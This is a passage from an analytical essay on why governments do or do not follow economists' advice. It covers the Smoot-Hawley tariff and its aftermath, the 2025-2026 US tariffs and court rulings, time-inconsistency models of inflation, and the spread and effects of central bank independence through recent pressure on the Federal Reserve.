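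Party loyalty is another possible explanation, though the parties were themselves long-standing coalitions of interests. In the House, Republicans voted 230 to 27 for the final bill and Democrats voted 150 to 15 against it, according to the economist Anthony O'Brien. Republicans had raised tariffs almost every time they returned to power since the Civil War. They drew support from manufacturers in the Northeast and Midwest, while Democrats drew support from Southern farmers who exported cotton. Of the fifteen House Democrats who voted for the bill, ten came from Louisiana or Florida, where sugar and citrus growers gained protection.

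### The economists' petition

Paul Douglas of the University of Chicago and Clair Wilcox of Swarthmore College drafted the petition. The first to sign included Irving Fisher, the Yale economist whose plan for the dollar Roosevelt's advisers later ignored, and Frank Taussig of Harvard, the first chairman of the government's Tariff Commission. *Economists Against Smoot-Hawley* reprints the full list along with Douglas's recollections. According to a press report from that May, *HIGHER TARIFFS BILL*, the petition had signers from 179 colleges in 46 states.

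The economists opposed "any measure which provides for a general upward revision of tariff rates" (reprinted in the Heritage Foundation's *Lessons on Free Trade From the Great Depression*). They predicted that consumers would pay more and that inefficient firms would expand behind the tariff. They expected most farmers to lose, because the tariff would raise the prices of what farmers bought but couldn't raise the world prices at which they sold cotton, pork, lard and wheat. They also expected exports to suffer, because foreigners who sold less to America would have fewer dollars to spend there and their governments would retaliate.

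The Mercatus Center's *The Smoot-Hawley Tariff and the Great Depression* says that most economists thought the bill would turn the recession into a worldwide depression. The petition contains no such forecast. The signers mentioned unemployment only to deny that a tariff would reduce it.

Nobody could plausibly accuse the economists of lobbying for themselves. *The Tariff Bill*, a 1930 editorial in the Swedish-language newspaper Svenska Tribunen-Nyheter, made this point by noting that they included Republicans and Democrats, conservatives and liberals. But because they had no stake in the tariff, they also had no votes or money to offer, and some lawmakers thought the lack of a stake disqualified them. Quartz quotes one who dismissed them as "college professors who never earned a dollar by the sweat of their brow".

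### Why Hoover signed

The economists had powerful allies. Secretary of State Henry Stimson spent two days trying to persuade Hoover to veto the bill, and Henry Ford spent an evening at the White House calling it "an economic stupidity". In a survey of 324 newspapers, 238 considered the bill against the national interest. Manufacturers by then supported it only half-heartedly, and farm organizations were sceptical or hostile. Lobbying therefore explains the bill's contents much better than it explains Hoover's decision to sign it.

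Hoover had asked for a tariff bill, and a Congress controlled by his own party had passed one. Several cabinet members threatened to resign if he vetoed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and breaking with the party could have lost him the 1932 nomination. He also said businesses needed an end to the uncertainty.

Hoover also had a less cynical reason. He disliked logrolling and thought the bill's "flexible tariff" would cure it. This provision let the president change a duty by up to 50% after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, a bipartisan body of experts. Hoover had threatened a veto to get it, and it mattered more to him than the duties did.

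But an earlier version of the flexible tariff had been law since 1922, and presidents had used it to raise duties in 33 of 38 cases. Irwin's *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (1998) lists some of the goods whose duties they cut, including live bobwhite quails and paintbrush handles. Congress had delegated the calculation to the commission's experts but given them a protectionist goal. They had to recommend whatever duty would equalize the costs of American and foreign producers. Countries gain from trade largely because their costs differ, so a duty that cancels the difference also cancels most of the gain.

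### Which predictions held

The economists had warned of retaliation, and some countries did retaliate. Canada, the largest trading partner of the United States, raised its duties on 16 American products in May 1930, before Hoover signed the tariff bill. These products made up about 30% of American exports to Canada, or around 5% of all American exports. In July Canadians elected a Conservative government that had campaigned for retaliation, and it raised tariffs further. Spain and Switzerland also retaliated. But Irwin thinks most of the tariff increases abroad had domestic causes, and O'Brien says the same of Britain's turn to protection in 1931.

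The prediction about prices was right, but the effect was small. The new duties made imports about 5–6% more expensive relative to other goods, at a time when imports were only 4% of national output. The general price level was falling so fast that few shoppers can have noticed. Farmers got no relief, as the petition had warned, although deflation hurt them far more than the tariff did. Export volume fell about 40% between 1930 and 1932. Imports fell by about as much, and Irwin attributes most of that to falling incomes. Incomes were falling in America's export markets too.

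The tariff almost certainly did not cause the Depression, and economists disagree about whether it made things worse. The downturn began in August 1929, ten months before the tariff became law, and an even larger tariff increase in 1922 was followed by a recovery. To estimate the most damage the tariff could have done, O'Brien blames it for the whole fall in exports up to 1931, which was worth 1.7% of national output. Doubling this to allow for the spending that exporters and their workers then cut gives 3.4%. Output fell by 16.5% over the same period, so even on this extreme assumption the tariff accounts for about a fifth of the fall. Irwin cites two smaller estimates, one that the tariff lowered output by 2% and another, by Barry Eichengreen, that it raised output by 2% because Americans switched to domestic goods.

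Deflation raised tariff rates in the early 1930s more than Congress did. Most duties were fixed sums, such as $1.125 on a ton of pig iron, and a fixed sum becomes a larger percentage as the price falls. A $1 duty is 25% of the price of a $4 article, but 50% if the price drops to $2. By Irwin's figures, the Smoot-Hawley Act raised the average tariff on dutiable goods from 40% to 47%, and falling prices then pushed it to almost 60% by 1932. Because the gold standard caused the deflation, it was also responsible for much of the rise in tariffs.

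### How the 1934 Act changed the outcome

Democrats won the White House and both houses of Congress in 1932. They had responded to earlier Republican tariffs by cutting them, as in 1913. This time unemployment was so high that even Cordell Hull, the new secretary of state and a lifelong opponent of high tariffs, thought it would be "folly" to ask Congress for a straightforward cut. Such a cut would also have done nothing about the barriers other countries had put up since 1930.

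Congress instead passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act in June 1934. It let the president negotiate agreements with other countries and change American duties by up to 50% to carry them out. A cut offered to one country applied to every country that had a most-favoured-nation treaty with the United States, which promised treatment as good as any other country's. Most importantly, Congress did not have to approve the agreements. Earlier deals had needed the Senate's consent, and none of the eleven that presidents negotiated under an 1897 law came to a vote. Congress kept some control by making the president's authority expire after three years unless renewed.

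This gave exporters a reason to lobby for lower tariffs. In the earlier example, suppose a foreign government offers to cut its duties if Washington removes the tariff, and that 800 American exporters would gain $100,000 each from the deal. The 1,000 producers still have $100 million to defend, but they now face a small, well-informed group with $80 million to win. Consumers can stay passive and still get their $1.50 back. Vote trading also becomes harder, because members of Congress vote on whether to renew the president's authority instead of on tariffs for particular goods, such as sugar or lumber.

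Few members of Congress changed their minds. Of the 178 House members who voted on both the 1930 tariff and the 1934 Act, only six, all Democrats, voted for both, according to research by Karen Schnietz that Irwin reports. In the House, 96% of Democrats voted for the Act and 98% of Republicans voted against it.

The change of party control explains why the Act passed and is the main objection to giving the institution all the credit. Exporters can't have been the reason, since almost no interest groups took part in the debate, when nobody yet knew how the president would use the new power. Republicans could have ended the programme if they had returned to office in the 1930s, and they promised to do so in their 1936 platform.

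But a change of party cannot explain why tariffs kept falling after Republicans won Congress in 1946. They let negotiations continue in Geneva, which led to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and another round of cuts. By then exporters did have something to defend. The 43% of Republican senators who voted to renew the Act in 1945 tended to come from states that produced more for export than average. The Chamber of Commerce, the Farm Bureau and some of the largest unions also supported it. In a poll that May, 75% of informed voters wanted the programme to continue.

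The Second World War complicates this evidence. It had wrecked the factories of America's main competitors, so American firms would have wanted open markets under almost any system for setting tariffs. The Cold War gave Republicans another reason to trade with allies. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who had called the 1934 Act "fascist", helped save the Geneva trade talks in 1947. In exchange, the government agreed to an "escape clause" that let it restore protection for industries seriously hurt by imports.

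Inflation also lowered the average tariff, which fell from 59% in 1932 to 12% in 1954. Irwin attributes only about 29% of this fall to negotiated cuts. Most of the rest came from rising prices, which shrank the fixed duties as a share of what goods cost. The agreements made the fall harder to reverse, since Congress would have risked losing foreign markets if it had raised duties again.

The best explanation is that an election put people who already favoured lower tariffs in power, and the 1934 Act then helped their policy outlast them by giving exporters a stake in it. The economists got much of what they had asked for in 1930 without winning the argument in Congress. Tariffs can also be cut without reciprocal agreements, and many developing countries later cut theirs largely on their own.

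### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Officials calculated each country's rate by dividing the US goods trade deficit with that country by US goods imports from it and halving the result, with a minimum of 10%. The formula didn't include the barriers American exporters faced in each country, although the name "reciprocal" suggested that the rates matched them. In 2024, the United States imported about $137 billion of goods from Vietnam and ran a deficit of about $123.5 billion, or just over 90% of imports. Half of that, rounded up to a whole percentage, gave Vietnam a tariff of 46%.

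Countries run deficits with some partners and surpluses with others for many reasons besides tariffs, so the result does not measure a country's trade barriers. The official formula looked more sophisticated because it also included two numbers from economic research, one for how strongly imports respond to their price, set at 4, and one for how much of a tariff shows up in that price, set at 0.25. Multiplied together they equal 1, so they had no effect on the result. Brent Neiman, a University of Chicago economist whose work the government had cited, objected that his research implied about 0.95 for the second number, which would have cut the calculated rates to roughly a quarter of their size. Officials seem to have cited the research to support a policy they had already chosen, which is the lamppost use of research that Alan Blinder describes.

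Economists opposed the tariffs almost unanimously. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, organized a declaration that attracted more signatures than the 1930 petition, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Anti-Tariff Declaration*. Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Larry Summers, a Treasury secretary under Clinton, wrote another letter for economists to sign. Petitions don't measure consensus well, because people who disagree don't sign. But in 2018, when the University of Chicago polled a panel of leading economists about a narrower set of tariffs, on steel and aluminium, none agreed that the tariffs would make Americans better off.

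Some of the signers' historical claims were weaker than their economic ones. Gramm and Summers blamed the 1930 tariff for helping to turn a crash and a growing financial crisis into a global depression, a much larger role than the estimates above support. The public was also sceptical of the new tariffs. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults disapproved of them and 39% approved.

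A week after the announcement, Trump suspended the higher rates for most countries and left the 10% minimum in place. He then used the threat of restoring them to negotiate deals. The tariffs rested on a 1977 emergency powers law that does not mention import taxes. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that it did not authorize them (Kaufman, *Supreme Court Strikes Down President Trump’s Tariffs*, 2026). The administration has been rebuilding them under other laws since then:

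| Legal basis | Scope | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers law of 1977 | Most countries, from 2025 | Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on February 20, 2026 |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, on balance-of-payments deficits | 10% worldwide, from February 2026 | Trade court ruled against them in May; they expired on July 24 |
| Section 301 of the same act, on forced labour | Nearly all US imports, from July 2026 | In effect; importers are suing |
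| Section 301, on excess manufacturing capacity | 14 economies | Proposed on November 25, 2026; not yet in effect |

The government kept collecting the Section 122 tariffs until they expired, because an appeals court allowed it while the case continued (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). In the forced-labour case, a spice importer and a watch importer argue that the government never properly showed what dozens of countries had done wrong (News From The States, *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, 2026).

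The latest tariff proposal covers China, the European Union, Japan, India and ten other economies. USTR (2026), the government's trade office, found that their policies lead to more manufacturing than markets can absorb and that this burdens American commerce. The proposed rates run from 15% for the European Union and Japan to 35% for Vietnam, whose rate would be 20% if it signed a trade agreement. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027, and USTR has not said when it will decide, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

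Economists have continued to object to tariffs. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* (2026), Christopher Gundermann argues that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity.

### Interests or one leader's beliefs?

Some producers clearly want these tariffs. In December 2026 USTR published a collection of supportive statements, including ones from the steelworkers' union and the cement industry, which EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026) summarizes. But USTR chose whom to quote, and some of the praise was still qualified. Dairy exporters mainly wanted access to foreign markets, and makers of consumer brands welcomed the recognition that some natural resources are unavailable at home. The separate tariffs on steel, which Trump doubled to 50% in June 2025, fit Olson's argument much better. They protect a small industry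 with a long history of lobbying, at the expense of many more firms and consumers that use steel.

Lobbying by organized interests is a poor explanation for a tariff on nearly everything. Such a tariff creates concentrated losers as well as winners, because many American manufacturers import parts and materials and many retailers depend on foreign goods. These firms can organize as easily as steelmakers can. They lobbied and sued, and they won some exemptions. Within days of the April 2025 announcement, the administration exempted smartphones and computers from the reciprocal rates. If lobbying had decided the whole policy, the result would more likely have been a patchwork of favours, as in 1930, than a worldwide minimum tariff.

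The order of events also suggests that the tariffs originated with the president. Reason says he chose a policy and then looked for a law to justify it, and the rates in the latest proposal fit that account. The 20% ceiling for China matches an arrangement from October 2025, and the 15% rates for Europe and Japan come from deals made before the government began investigating excess capacity in March 2026. In Econbrowser's *Enhancing Affordability, Trump Style* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn predicted "verbal gymnastics" from any trained economist who had to explain what excess capacity means.

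Trump has held these views since at least 1987, when he paid for full-page newspaper advertisements that accused Japan and other allies of taking advantage of the United States and proposed taxing them. He may also have expected tariffs to win votes, since many towns that lost factories to Chinese imports had reason to distrust economists who had expected their workers to find new jobs. But a politician who only wanted those votes could have protected a few industries and avoided raising prices for everyone else. Trump's beliefs better explain the size and breadth of the tariffs, though organized interests better explain many of the exceptions.

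This makes the recent episode more like the gold standard than like 1930, except that the mistaken theory belonged mostly to one man and his allies. It also shows a weakness in the 1934 solution. Congress moved tariff decisions to the president because a president was less likely to give in to local producers, and for decades most presidents did prefer lower tariffs. Over the years, Congress passed more laws that let presidents raise tariffs on their own, so a president who believed in high tariffs could impose them without trading votes in Congress.

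The courts have been the main check on tariffs so far, but they ruled on what the laws allow, not on whether tariffs are good policy. Importers with money at stake brought the cases. The government has had to refund the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, and by October 2026 customs officials had cleared nearly 16 million more imports in the third phase of refunds (Law360, *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*). The refunds go to the importers, who kept the paperwork. Shoppers who paid higher prices mostly have no claim, and few lost enough to make one worth pursuing.

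## Governments could not keep their promises: inflation and central bank independence

A government can believe economists' advice, want to follow it and face no lobby against it, and still fail to follow it. In the 1970s almost every government said it wanted low inflation. But a promise of low inflation works only if people believe it, and once they do, the government gains by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to promise is no longer the best to carry out once people have acted on the promise.

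Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its modern form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will protect them. So they build there, and the government builds the dams. It makes the best choice available at each step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

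### Why nobody believes the promise

Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the argument for inflation in two papers in 1983. Surprise inflation is tempting because employers and workers agree on pay in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms charge for their goods, and firms hire more people. A simple version of the government's payoff is

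*b*(π − πe) − (*a*/2)π²

where π is inflation and πe is the inflation people expected. The number *b* is what the government gains from each point of surprise inflation, and *a* measures how much it dislikes inflation itself. Because the cost depends on the square of inflation, going from 4% to 5% hurts more than going from 0% to 1%.

When the government chooses inflation, π, people have already signed contracts based on the inflation they expect, πe. Raising inflation slightly adds *b* per percentage point to the government's payoff and subtracts *a*π per point, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, it chooses 5% inflation whatever people expect. But people can work this out too, so they expect 5% and are not surprised by it.

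| People expect | Government chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 − 12.5 = −12.5 |
| 5% | 0% | −25 − 0 = −25 |

The government ends up with −12.5 and would prefer the 0 in the top row. It can't get that result by promising zero inflation, because if people believed the promise, it would do better by choosing 5%. If people don't believe the promise and the government keeps it anyway, wages rise by 5% while prices stay flat, firms lay people off, and the government gets its worst result. An economist who explained this to the finance minister would not change the outcome, because the minister's best choice would still be 5%.

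A government that cares about its reputation can credibly promise lower inflation. Barro and Gordon assumed that after a broken promise people expect the high rate for one period, and that the government values the next period's payoff at a fraction δ of this one's. With the numbers above, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 5(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, that is about 0.3%. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the government expects to lose the next election, it is about 1.7%. If δ is 0, because the government cares nothing about the future, it is 5%.

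### Rogoff's central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government solve this problem by handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than it does. Suppose the government appoints a central banker whose *a* is 5, while its own is still 1. The banker chooses 5/5 = 1% inflation, and people expect 1%. Judged by the government's own preferences, the result improves from −12.5 to −0.5.

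In this simple version, the ideal banker would care only about inflation. Rogoff's model also includes shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, that raise inflation and unemployment together. A banker who cared only about inflation would respond to such a shock by causing a deep recession. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does but still cares about unemployment.

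Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) argues that delegation only moves the problem, since a government that can't keep a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the central banker alone. The best reply is that independence still makes the inflation promise harder to break. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them in an afternoon. Changing a law or dismissing a governor takes longer and happens in public, and investors may demand higher interest on government debt in the meantime. How much independence helps depends largely on how hard it is to fire central bankers.

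Alan Blinder raised a different doubt in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), writing that he never saw or felt the temptation to create surprise inflation while he was at the Federal Reserve. But the Fed was already independent, so his experience is little evidence of how a politician facing an election would behave.

White House tapes show President Nixon pressing Arthur Burns, the Fed chair, for easier money before the 1972 election. Inflation rose from about 3% that year to 11% in 1974, although the end of price controls and an oil embargo caused part of the increase. Nixon wanted votes, whereas the government in Barro and Gordon's model tries to do what is best for the public and still produces too much inflation. Giving control of monetary policy to an independent central bank can help with both problems, so evidence that it works doesn't show which problem governments had.

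### Did governments know better?

The inflation of the 1970s could also be a case of mistaken theory. In the 1960s many economists thought that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted somewhat higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued late in the decade that the gain would last only until people came to expect the inflation. So governments had no expert consensus to follow until some time in the 1970s.

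Christina and David Romer traced policymakers' beliefs through the Fed's records in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (2002). They found that officials were at first too optimistic about how low unemployment could go, and later doubted that a recession would reduce inflation much. Burns gave a more political account in a 1979 lecture, *The Anguish of Central Banking*. He thought that the Fed had the power to stop inflation, but that the country would not have tolerated what was required.

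Determined leaders could keep their promise of low inflation without Rogoff's remedy. Paul Volcker became Fed chair in 1979 and, without any new legal independence, let interest rates rise to around 20%. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983. Over the same years, British inflation fell from 18% to below 5%, even though the government still controlled interest rates.

But bringing inflation down put many people out of work. American unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, and British unemployment passed three million. If workers and firms had believed the promise from the start, they would have agreed to smaller pay rises, and fewer people would probably have lost their jobs. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which a government keeps a promise that people didn't believe. The lack of credibility helps explain why ending the inflation was so painful, although mistaken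 beliefs explain much of how it began.

### How the advice was adopted

New Zealand acted first, with the Reserve Bank Act of 1989. Inflation there had been in double digits for most of the time since the mid-1970s, and finance ministers could direct monetary policy. The Act gave the central bank one main task, keeping prices stable. The minister and the governor had to sign a public agreement on an inflation target, initially 0–2%, and the minister could dismiss a governor who failed to meet it. The minister could override the target, but had to do so publicly.

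The Labour government that passed the act was heading for a heavy defeat in 1990, and its reformers wanted to make their policies hard to undo. This fits the reputation argument well, since a government that expects to lose power has little reputation left to protect. Inflation was within the target range by the end of 1991, but it had already fallen far below its 1987 peak before the act passed, so the law secured a change that politicians had already begun.

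In continental Europe, central bank independence was part of a bargain. The Maastricht treaty of 1992 required countries to make their central banks independent before they could join the common currency. Germany's Bundesbank had one of the best inflation records in the world, and Germans did not want to give up the mark for money that other countries' politicians could inflate. France and Italy accepted the German model to get the common currency. The European Central Bank's independence is unusually hard to revoke because every member state has to agree to a change in the treaty.

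Two British governments were advised to make the Bank of England independent, and the second agreed. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, then in charge of the Treasury, proposed it to Margaret Thatcher, who turned him down. On May 6, 1997, five days after Labour won an election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank control of interest rates. His adviser Ed Balls had argued for this in a 1992 pamphlet. Balls had studied at Harvard under Larry Summers, who was then working on the best-known study of central bank independence.

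A party that investors distrust has the most to gain from giving up control of interest rates, and Labour had been in power during two sterling crises in the 1960s and 1970s. The markets' reaction suggests that the move worked. Ordinary government bonds lose value when inflation rises and index-linked bonds don't, so the gap between their yields reflects the inflation investors expect. The gap for long-term bonds narrowed by about half a percentage point soon after Brown's announcement.

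Many other countries followed New Zealand within a few years. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade (2008), in *Central Bank Independence and Transparency*, found that the average country's score on a 0-to-1 index of legal independence rose from 0.30 in the 1980s to 0.61 in 2003. This was fast for economic advice, since Rogoff had published his remedy only in 1985.

### Why so many governments agreed

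The inflation of the 1970s made voters and politicians willing to try something new. But it doesn't explain the timing of central bank independence very well, because most rich countries had brought inflation down before they changed their laws, and the central banks of Germany and the United States had already been independent for decades.

Outside pressure explains the timing better. *Globalization Pressures and the State* (2005), by Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén, covers 71 countries in the 1990s. Countries were more likely to strengthen their central banks if they depended more on foreign trade, foreign investment or loans from international lenders, and if their trading partners had already done so. *IMF Conditionality and Central Bank Independence* (2019), by Andreas Kern, Bernhard Reinsberg and Matthias Rau-Göhring, found that governments that had accepted International Monetary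 Fund loan conditions about their central banks ended up with more independent ones. Some of these governments may have wanted the reform anyway and used the Fund as an excuse.

Bankers and bondholders also had reason to support independence, because inflation reduces the value of the money they are owed. They are a small and well-organized group, so concentrated interests were on the economists' side. Politicians benefited personally too. Raising interest rates is unpopular because it makes mortgages more expensive, and a minister who can't raise them can't easily be blamed for it. Blinder's point about closing military bases applies here as well.

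Economists offered a specific remedy, central bank independence, when governments had grown tired of inflation and foreign investors and lenders were asking for reassurance. It required politicians to give up little that they wanted to keep. Economists also did not have to defeat an organized opposition, as they did over tariffs. Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributed to governments adopting the remedy.

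### Does independence lower inflation?

The most influential evidence came from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared central bank independence in 16 industrial countries, scored from 1 (least independent) to 4, with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3%. The United States scored 3.5 and averaged 4.1%, Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%, and New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no downside.

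Adam Posen, who later served on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, argued that opposition to inflation produced both central bank independence and low inflation, rather than independence causing low inflation. Germans strongly disliked inflation, and a public like that would get both. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen concentrated on the financial sector. He scored countries on how able and willing their banks were to fight inflation, using features such as whether the central bank also supervised them and whether the party system gave lobbies access. This score predicted both independence and low inflation. Once he controlled for it, independence no longer predicted inflation.

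Posen also tested the theory. If independence makes promises believable, countries with independent central banks should be able to reduce inflation with less unemployment. In a 1998 study of industrial countries, he found no such advantage. Some of the most economically damaging disinflations happened in Germany, which had the most trusted central bank. This finding is a serious problem for the credibility argument, but less of one for the simpler claim that independent bankers are more willing to cause a recession.

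His own statistical test has limits too. It covers fewer than twenty countries, and central bank independence and financial opposition to inflation tend to go together in them, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. The experts who scored each country's political features also already knew its inflation record.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. Legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, a better predictor of inflation was how often the central bank governor was replaced, which suggests that some governments ignored their own laws. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) examined what happened to inflation after countries gave their central banks more legal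 independence. It fell most where constraints on politicians were moderate. Countries with strong constraints had less of a problem to solve, while politicians under weak constraints could get round the new law.

The most recent studies disagree:

- Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, covered 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. They found that more legal independence went with lower inflation there too.
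- Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi (2021) used statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation. They did not find strong support for the idea that years of independence lower inflation.
- Luis Jácome and Samuel Pienknagura (2022), at the International Monetary Fund, put together a century of data for 17 Latin American countries. Inflation fell steadily after countries made their central banks more independent, and very high inflation became less likely, especially if the bank also stopped lending to the government.

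The Latin American evidence deserves the most weight, because it covers the same countries in periods of more and less central bank independence. But even there, governments chose when to reform, and they often took other measures against inflation at the same time. Inflation also fell in the 1990s in countries such as Canada that hardly changed their central bank laws.

Central bank independence probably lowers inflation where politicians would otherwise raise it and where they respect the law. Where the public already punishes inflation, it may add little. Britain falls between these cases, and its experience is encouraging. *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, 2010) found that investors' forecasts of British inflation many years ahead moved with each month's economic news before the Bank of England became independent in 1997,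 but mostly stopped doing so afterwards.

### The democratic objection

Interest rates affect whether people have jobs and can afford homes, so it is fair to ask why unelected officials should set them. Friedman opposed inflation, but in a 1962 essay he objected that an independent central bank concentrates power in a few people and makes policy depend on who they happen to be. He preferred a fixed rule for the growth of the money supply.

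The usual reply comes from Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), which distinguishes goals from instruments. Elected politicians should choose the goal, and the central bank should choose the interest rate that will achieve it. Britain does this. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. Voters who want higher inflation can elect a government that raises the target.

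The reply is weaker in the United States. Congress told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. The European Central Bank also defined its own target. Even in Britain, the Bank decides how quickly to bring inflation back to 2%. Doing it in one year instead of three can put many more people out of work, so the Bank is choosing who should bear the hardship, and expertise cannot settle that choice.

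Delegating decisions to experts is easiest to justify when the task is technical, the public can check the results, and the decisions don't mainly take from one group to give to another. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Guido Tabellini, 2007) reaches a broadly similar conclusion. Monetary policy meets these conditions better than most policies because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. Trade and tax policy meet them less well. A proposal to delegate decisions to AI would have to meet them too.

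Experts can also be wrong when governments delegate decisions to them, as the interwar Bank of England was. In October 2026, Fed chair Kevin Warsh acknowledged that inflation had been above target for nearly six years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026)).

### How often politicians interfere

Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) uses analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10% of the banks faced political pressure, nearly always to lower interest rates. Banks with strong legal independence were not much less likely to face it, and pressure was associated with higher inflation.

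Thomas Drechsel (2024) estimated the effects of such pressure in the United States using records of presidents' meetings and calls with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Most of these contacts involved no pressure, so he used Nixon's campaign against Burns to identify it in the data. He estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by 7–8% without raising output. This is what the model predicts for a government that people have stopped believing. But the estimate depends heavily on one president and a decade with two oil shocks.

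Turkey is the clearest recent example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while inflation was rising. By October 2022 official inflation had passed 85%, far higher than in other countries facing the same rise in energy prices. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team, which raised the rate from 8.5% to 50%. Experience seems to have changed his policy, as it changed British officials' minds after 1931.

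### The Federal Reserve since 2025

President Trump has pressed the Fed for lower interest rates throughout his second term. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the central bank over his testimony about a building renovation. Powell called the subpoenas a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates.

Trump's attempt to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook went further. The Fed's seven governors each have one of the twelve votes on interest rates. They serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace most of them, and the law lets a president remove one only "for cause". A president who could fire governors at will would need only four new ones for a majority of the board.

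In August 2025 Trump announced he was removing Cook over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president had tried to remove a Fed official since Congress created the central bank in 1913, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook sued, and lower courts let her stay in office during the case.

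On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being removed. The majority also upheld the law that protects governors. It held that sufficient cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties, but it did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was sufficient.

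The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Presidents can now generally fire senior executive officials at will, and the Fed is so far the only exception. American politicians can still delegate decisions to other expert bodies, but they can no longer promise that a president will leave the experts in place.

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" and ordered Cook to attend a hearing at the White House (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, and two other Trump appointees. Cook declined to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate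 in White House hearing* (2026)). Officials have threatened to go ahead without her.

Trump has had less success with interest rates. Warsh, whom he chose to succeed Powell, took over in May 2026 and has not delivered the cuts Trump wants. In September the Fed raised rates for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75–4%. Trump responded that rates should be 1% or less (CNA, *Trump lashes out at Fed after Warsh backs rate hike*, 2026). He blamed a "hostile" board but defended Warsh (Carter, *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*, 2026).

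The Fed held rates steady on October 28, days before the midterm elections. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase, and Warsh mostly avoided explaining why the majority had not wanted one, according to Rainey (2026) in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*. Ten of the twelve members voted to hold, and the official reason, that they wanted more data, is an ordinary one, though a suspicious observer could see the decision as a concession to the president. Outsiders usually can't tell whether pressure has changed a decision, which is one reason even unsuccessful pressure can damage trust in a central bank.

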